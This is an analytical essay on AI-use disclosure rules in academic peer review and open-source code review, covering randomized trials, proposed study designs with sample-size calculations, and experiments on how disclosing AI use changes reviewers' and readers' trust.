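Random assignment solves most of these problems, because chance alone decides who is under the rule. ICML and NeurIPS both planned randomized comparisons for their 2026 reviews, though not for papers. In its policy, written before reviewing began, ICML said only that the results might appear in a peer-reviewed publication. NeurIPS's description includes the design but no results.

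ICML allowed its programme chairs to randomly assign some reviewers to either its ban on language models or its policy of limited use. Reviewers with a preference got the policy they wanted, so the random comparison could only include the 8,387 who had accepted either policy. It would provide little evidence about people with strong views, who may use AI quite differently.

Some reviewers broke the ban, which also complicates ICML's comparison. If the rates of AI use in Kim and colleagues' survey (22.5 per cent under the ban and 91.5 per cent under the permissive policy) held for the randomly assigned reviewers, the two groups' rates would differ by 69 percentage points. A difference of 0.10 points in review quality would then imply that AI use itself had an effect of about 0.14 points (0.10/0.69), provided the policies affected quality only through AI use. The undivided difference is the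 right figure for organisers choosing a policy, because it includes the effect of people ignoring the policy.

For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without AI help, with a language model built into the reviewing website, or with the same model and more structured guidance. Area chairs were to assess the reviews without knowing which kind they were. Both the reviewers and the papers' authors had to consent. The experiment can show whether AI help improves reviews, but not whether requiring disclosure does. The website logs every exchange with its own model, but it can't record when a reviewer assigned to work unaided consults another chatbot.

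### A trial of a disclosure rule

A software foundation could test a disclosure rule by recruiting projects that don't have one and randomly choosing half to adopt it immediately and half to adopt it six months later. New AI models and bad months would then affect both groups alike. Researchers would compare all contributions in the two groups, whether or not AI use was declared, so they would not need to know who had used AI.

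The main outcome could be the share of merged changes that need a verified fix within 30 days, judged by people who don't know which group a project is in. Researchers should also record the hours maintainers spend on review, since saving time may be the rule's main benefit. A third group of projects could ask for evidence, such as a test log, instead of a statement about AI. That would show whether checking the work improves quality more than disclosing how it was made.

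The trial would have to be large, because few changes need a fix. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

changes, where *p* is the average fix rate and *d* the difference to detect. To detect a fall from 3.7 to 3.0 per cent, each group needs about 10,400 merged changes. Changes in one project resemble one another, which could plausibly triple that number. At 100 changes per project, each group would need roughly 310 projects.

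If a rule drives careless contributors away, some will send their patches to projects that have not yet adopted it, and comparing the two groups of projects will exaggerate the rule's benefit. Researchers would need to follow the same accounts across both groups to see how often this happens.

A large publisher could run a similar trial more easily, since it already sets the rules for thousands of journals. It could randomly assign journals to add a detailed AI statement to the submission form, to check every reference automatically before review, as Topaz's team recommends, or to carry on as before. At the early 2026 rate of one affected paper in 277, each group would need about 13,000 published papers to detect a halving of fabricated references, and somewhat more because papers in the same journal are alike. The automatic check would probably reduce fabricated references more than the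 AI statement would, because it can catch a fake reference that the author never noticed. Researchers would have to assess other aspects of the papers to see whether the statement had improved them.

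## How disclosure changes trust in the work and its author

Readers may judge a contribution more harshly if its author declares AI use, even if it is as good as any other. Authors' fear of this disclosure penalty helps to explain why so few declare. Experiments suggest that the fear is justified only in some settings, depending on who judges the work, how much the AI did, and how used the judges are to AI.

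### The cost of admitting it

The best-known evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments. In each, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not. The university's account of the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less. Ober reports more than 5,000 participants, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, gives the number as more than 3,000.

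Schilke and Reimann looked for ways to reduce the loss of trust that follows disclosure. Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to a summary by OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the work. Mandatory disclosure therefore doesn't seem to protect people who comply from losing trust.

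Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Someone who stays silent therefore avoids a moderate loss of trust but risks a larger one, much as in the simple model of when declaring AI use is worthwhile. Here, though, readers impose the sanction themselves, without any decision by an editor.

In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to three doubts: whether using AI is normal for the task, whether the person is committed to the work, and whether the result reflects the person's own judgement. They first asked 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. In a later experiment, disclosure made the work seem less typical, which raised doubts about commitment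 and authenticity and lowered trust.

People also seem to mind help from AI more than help from a person. In a 2023 experiment that Mirończuk describes, Niszczota and Conway told 402 members of the American public about a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a doctoral student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, expected it to produce less accurate work, and trusted the researcher less to run future projects. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Reif and colleagues, that people see employees who get help from AI as less competent and motivated than those who get help from other people.

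### Judging the same text or code

Few of these participants were doing anything like peer review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that no study has yet tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. The closest experiments used abstracts and found little or no penalty for disclosure.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who were told that a language model had helped with a research abstract trusted it more. Readers who were told nothing often became suspicious, even of abstracts that people had written unaided. Leysen and colleagues describe what is probably the same experiment, in which machine learning experts rated three versions of an abstract, one written by people, one written by a model and one edited by a model. Readers who knew which was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess,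 and most often chose the edited version. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a randomised trial that simulated peer review, found that carefully edited AI-generated abstracts could do as well as or better than human ones. Authors edited the AI-generated abstracts more when they knew that AI had written them.

A reader can judge most of an abstract's qualities on the page, so an abstract is a poor stand-in for a paper. Code is closer to the real problem because a patch can look right and be wrong. Four experiments varied the label on code that reviewers judged. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent one and summarises the results of Gai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues describe the fourth, by Singh and colleagues.

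| Experiment | Reviewers | What the label described | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, before chatbots | 37 students | A fully automatic repair tool | Slightly lower acceptance |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers at a large Chinese technology company | An engineer who used AI | Author rated 9% less competent |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | AI instead of a person as the source of a revision | None detected |
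| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | An engineer who used AI | None detected |

Butler and colleagues had each engineer review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the commit message said that the author had used AI, and whether the author was described as a beginner or a principal engineer, a senior rank. On a standardised scale, the AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.034, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. The beginner's title lowered them by 0.178. The second result makes the first more believable because it shows that the experiment could detect bias from a label.

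However, some engineers may have missed the AI label. They mentioned AI in their written feedback in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and 7 of 236 without it, and Butler and colleagues did not ask them whether they had noticed the label. If only half noticed it, the effect on those who did would be twice the measured effect, and a fall of up to 0.26 would still be possible.

### What reviewers demand of AI-authored pull requests

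Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they treat pull requests that people wrote and those that AI mostly generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also has 239 respondents. Both papers have the same four authors, started with 261 responses, excluded 22, list the same countries in the same proportions, and carry the same ethics approval number. They report answers to different questions from one survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

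| Answer | Human-written | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low trust at the start | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
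| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Likely to accept, without further explanation, a tested clean-up meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |

The shift from tests to personal reasoning is the most burdensome change for reviewers. Respondents ran tests more often for AI-authored changes but accepted them less often as grounds for approval. For security-sensitive code, the gap in willingness to accept tests was only three points (8.4 per cent for human-authored changes and 5.4 per cent for AI-authored ones), because reviewers wanted an explanation from almost everyone.

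About a quarter of respondents initially trusted AI-authored and human-authored changes equally, and 11 per cent trusted AI-authored changes more. Rahman and colleagues caution that each question about human work came before its AI counterpart on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. In the questions about accepting changes, the AI version also put more emphasis on human explanation. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they reported in the survey.

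Newcomers lose more than others because reviewers can't rely on a track record, which 78 per cent of respondents used to judge human-written changes. If a newcomer who might never return submitted a pull request that seemed AI-assisted, 81 per cent would apply some special handling. The most common condition, chosen by 56 per cent, was that the contributor show they understood the change before review. A third would hold the newcomer to a higher standard than an established contributor, but only 13 per cent would close work that looked like unmodified AI output. Written policies are much harsher, and their most common countermeasure is to close pull requests with little or no review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggests that overloaded projects may write closure into policy while individual reviewers prefer to give contributors a chance, or that respondents wanted to sound fair.

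That path depends on how newcomers behave during the review. Respondents gave great weight to a professional response to early feedback (82 per cent) and to real evidence of testing (81 per cent), but little to an active GitHub profile (23 per cent). They were also less willing to teach. One described a pull request with little visible human work as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". Beginners who use AI carefully could lose the mentoring that makes a first contribution worthwhile, unless reviewers can see that care.

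### Prejudice or reasonable caution

Lower trust in work labeled as AI-assisted could be prejudice, even when the work is just as good. Butler and colleagues cite a study in which GitHub projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, but less often when it was visible. An AI label might cause similar bias. But lower trust could also be sensible, because someone who generated a patch may not understand it.

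Experiments with identical work can't settle this by themselves, since reviewers rarely know for certain whether a patch is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of undeclared patches and 25 per cent of declared ones come from people who don't understand them. A careful reviewer would start out warier of a declared patch, even one that happened to be perfect. Now suppose the reviewer asks a question that 95 per cent of those who understand their patch answer well, but only 20 per cent of the others. After a good answer, the chance that the contributor doesn't understand the patch is

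(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

for the declared patch, and 2.3 per cent for the undeclared one. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to about 4. A reviewer who remained just as wary after the good answer would be showing something closer to prejudice.

The most useful evidence would therefore show whether the trust penalty for disclosing AI use shrinks when authors demonstrate that they understand the work. Schilke and Reimann's experiments don't show this. Sceptical readers have good reason to discount a statement that a human reviewed the output, because anybody can write one. The penalty for disclosing AI proofreading is harder to justify as caution, because using AI to correct grammar is almost no evidence of whether an author understands the work, unless participants suspected that the person had used AI for more than they admitted.

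The penalty should also match the real difference in quality, but studies disagree on whether agents' merged code needs more repairs than people's. Although those studies provide little evidence about the patches that reviewers see first, they make it hard to justify a large, permanent gap in trust between contributors to the same project.

The evidence is mixed on whether labeling code as AI-generated improves reviewers' decisions. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants worked on code from a language model. Those who knew its source checked it more in some respects and did better at some of the work. Singh and colleagues showed developers both correct and incorrect revisions, and the label made no detectable difference to which ones they accepted. Complexity mattered more, since developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when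 the code was complicated.

Microsoft's engineers rated identical code as less readable when it was labeled as a beginner's, even though readers can judge readability from the code itself. Gai and colleagues reported that the AI penalty varied with the author's gender. Both results are hard to explain as reasonable guesses about the author's understanding.

An experiment could test whether the penalty for disclosing AI use reflects reasonable caution or prejudice. Reviewers would judge sound and faulty patches, with and without an AI label, and half of them would see the contributor answer a technical question. If reviewers are being reasonably cautious, the label would make them catch more faults, and a good answer would remove most of the penalty. If they are prejudiced, the label would make them reject more sound patches whatever the contributor answered. Until someone runs this experiment,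 the survey answers look mostly like caution, because respondents were thinking of code that was mostly AI-generated and asked for evidence and a person who would take responsibility for it. The penalties that lay participants imposed for minor AI help look more like prejudice.

### Whether the penalty fades

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In the University of Arizona's *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less*, they left open whether this effect would fade as AI became more common. Their later explanation gives a reason to expect it to. If the loss of trust starts with the feeling that using AI is unusual, it should weaken once most people use it.

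The results from software companies fit this. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers who didn't use AI rated AI-assisted engineers 0.46 standard deviations less competent, while reviewers who used it rated them only 0.02 lower. If a share *a* of reviewers use AI, the average penalty is

0.46(1 − *a*) + 0.02*a*

Adoption at that company was 41 per cent, so the formula gives 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues measured overall. At Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of participants used AI to write code, so the formula gives 0.03, which is too small for Butler and colleagues to have detected.

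The calculation assumes that people who adopt AI later become as tolerant as early adopters. They may not, since enthusiasts usually adopt first and later adopters may use the tools only because their employer expects it. Butler and colleagues note that in Schilke and Reimann's combined results, the penalty was smaller among people who favour technology but did not disappear.

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests, and those with more exposure trusted them only slightly more. This may differ from the Microsoft result because the Microsoft label described a colleague who had used a tool, whereas the survey described code that AI had mostly produced. Microsoft's engineers were also judging someone their employer had hired, while open-source maintainers often deal with strangers. Ordinary AI assistance may be losing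 its stigma among programmers, but reviewers still seem wary of generated code that nobody clearly takes responsibility for.

Disclosure may also stop distinguishing authors. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use sections of 160 submissions to ICLR 2027, where the section is compulsory, and found that all of them reported some use of AI. When every paper discloses AI use, disclosure gives reviewers a reason to mark a paper down only if they object to the particular use it reports.

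### Bare labels and specific statements

Leysen and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the content of the disclosure statement. They took 150 of these submissions and replaced the AI-use section with versions ranging from no AI use, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that ran the experiments and drafted the paper, to an AI that did everything. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews of these versions on a conference review form.

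None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly different ratings for help with writing, code or research than for no AI use. Three gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described an agent, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done all the work. That last statement was the only one describing AI use that left out the authors' promise to take responsibility, which may explain part of the lower ratings. In a simulated conference where one such reviewer decided alone, disclosing an agent led to the rejection of 8 to 18 per cent of otherwise accepted papers, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway. Human reviewers may react differently, but conferences have begun to give AI-written reviews to the people who make decisions.

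Studies of human readers also suggest that the penalty grows with the AI's role. Leysen and colleagues cite one in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and another in which the label "AI-generated" did harm mainly when people took it to mean full automation. A specific statement should therefore help an author who used AI a little, because readers may assume more from a bare label, but hurt one who used it a lot. Schilke and Reimann's participants still penalised AI proofreading, but Ober doesn't report whether they penalised it less than unspecified AI use.

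Detailed disclosure may lower readers' trust in an article even if they prefer it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, one line, or a detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted to be able to look up the details, but the paper describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the articles. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises other studies, which found penalties in news and effects in both directions in advertising, all with American, Dutch or British participants.

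Code reviewers say they want to know what a human did. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 12 per cent of respondents considered a summary of generated and manually edited parts among the most useful things to receive with a human-written change, compared with 36 per cent for an AI-authored one. The share who chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" was 16 per cent for human-written changes and 34 per cent for AI-authored ones. Naming somebody to maintain the code was no more popular for AI-authored changes. Respondents apparently wanted a person to accept responsibility for a particular change and be able to answer for it. Rahman and colleagues propose comparing bare labels with evidence that reviewers can check, which would show whether such statements restore trust or only sound reassuring.

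### When most people ignore the rule

A disclosure rule also affects people's trust in contributions that declare nothing. As with the Linux kernel's AI tag, a missing statement means little when few people comply. At the BMJ journals, where authors declared AI use for 5.7 per cent of manuscripts and may have used it for 52 per cent, the chance that a manuscript without a declaration involved AI was

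(0.52 − 0.057) / (1 − 0.057) ≈ 49%

If nine in ten users had declared, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. Authors who didn't use AI therefore lose the most when a disclosure rule is widely ignored, because readers can't tell them apart from authors who used it and didn't say so.

Experiments suggest that this kind of uncertainty makes readers suspicious of everyone. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people who believe they are reading a mixture of human and AI work distrust the writing they think is AI-made. A journal whose disclosure rule few authors follow publishes such a mixture. *LLM or Human?* similarly found that readers were suspicious of unlabelled abstracts written by humans.

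None of these studies measured trust in the institution. Readers might decide that the editors are careless or the authors dishonest. They might also decide that the rule is badly drawn, particularly if it covers uses they regard as trivial, and think no less of anybody for ignoring it. The Linux kernel's maintainers mostly blamed the rule. A researcher could test this by telling readers about three otherwise identical journals: one with no AI rule, one whose rule most authors follow, and one whose rule most ignore. The readers would then rate the same article without an AI declaration, its author and the journal's editors.

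Schilke told Ober that people who disclose something that reflects badly on them may lose more trust than they gain by being open. The same may be true of publishers. The European Association of Science Editors has called for regular compliance reports, but a journal that published its own low declaration rate might look worse than a journal that never checked.
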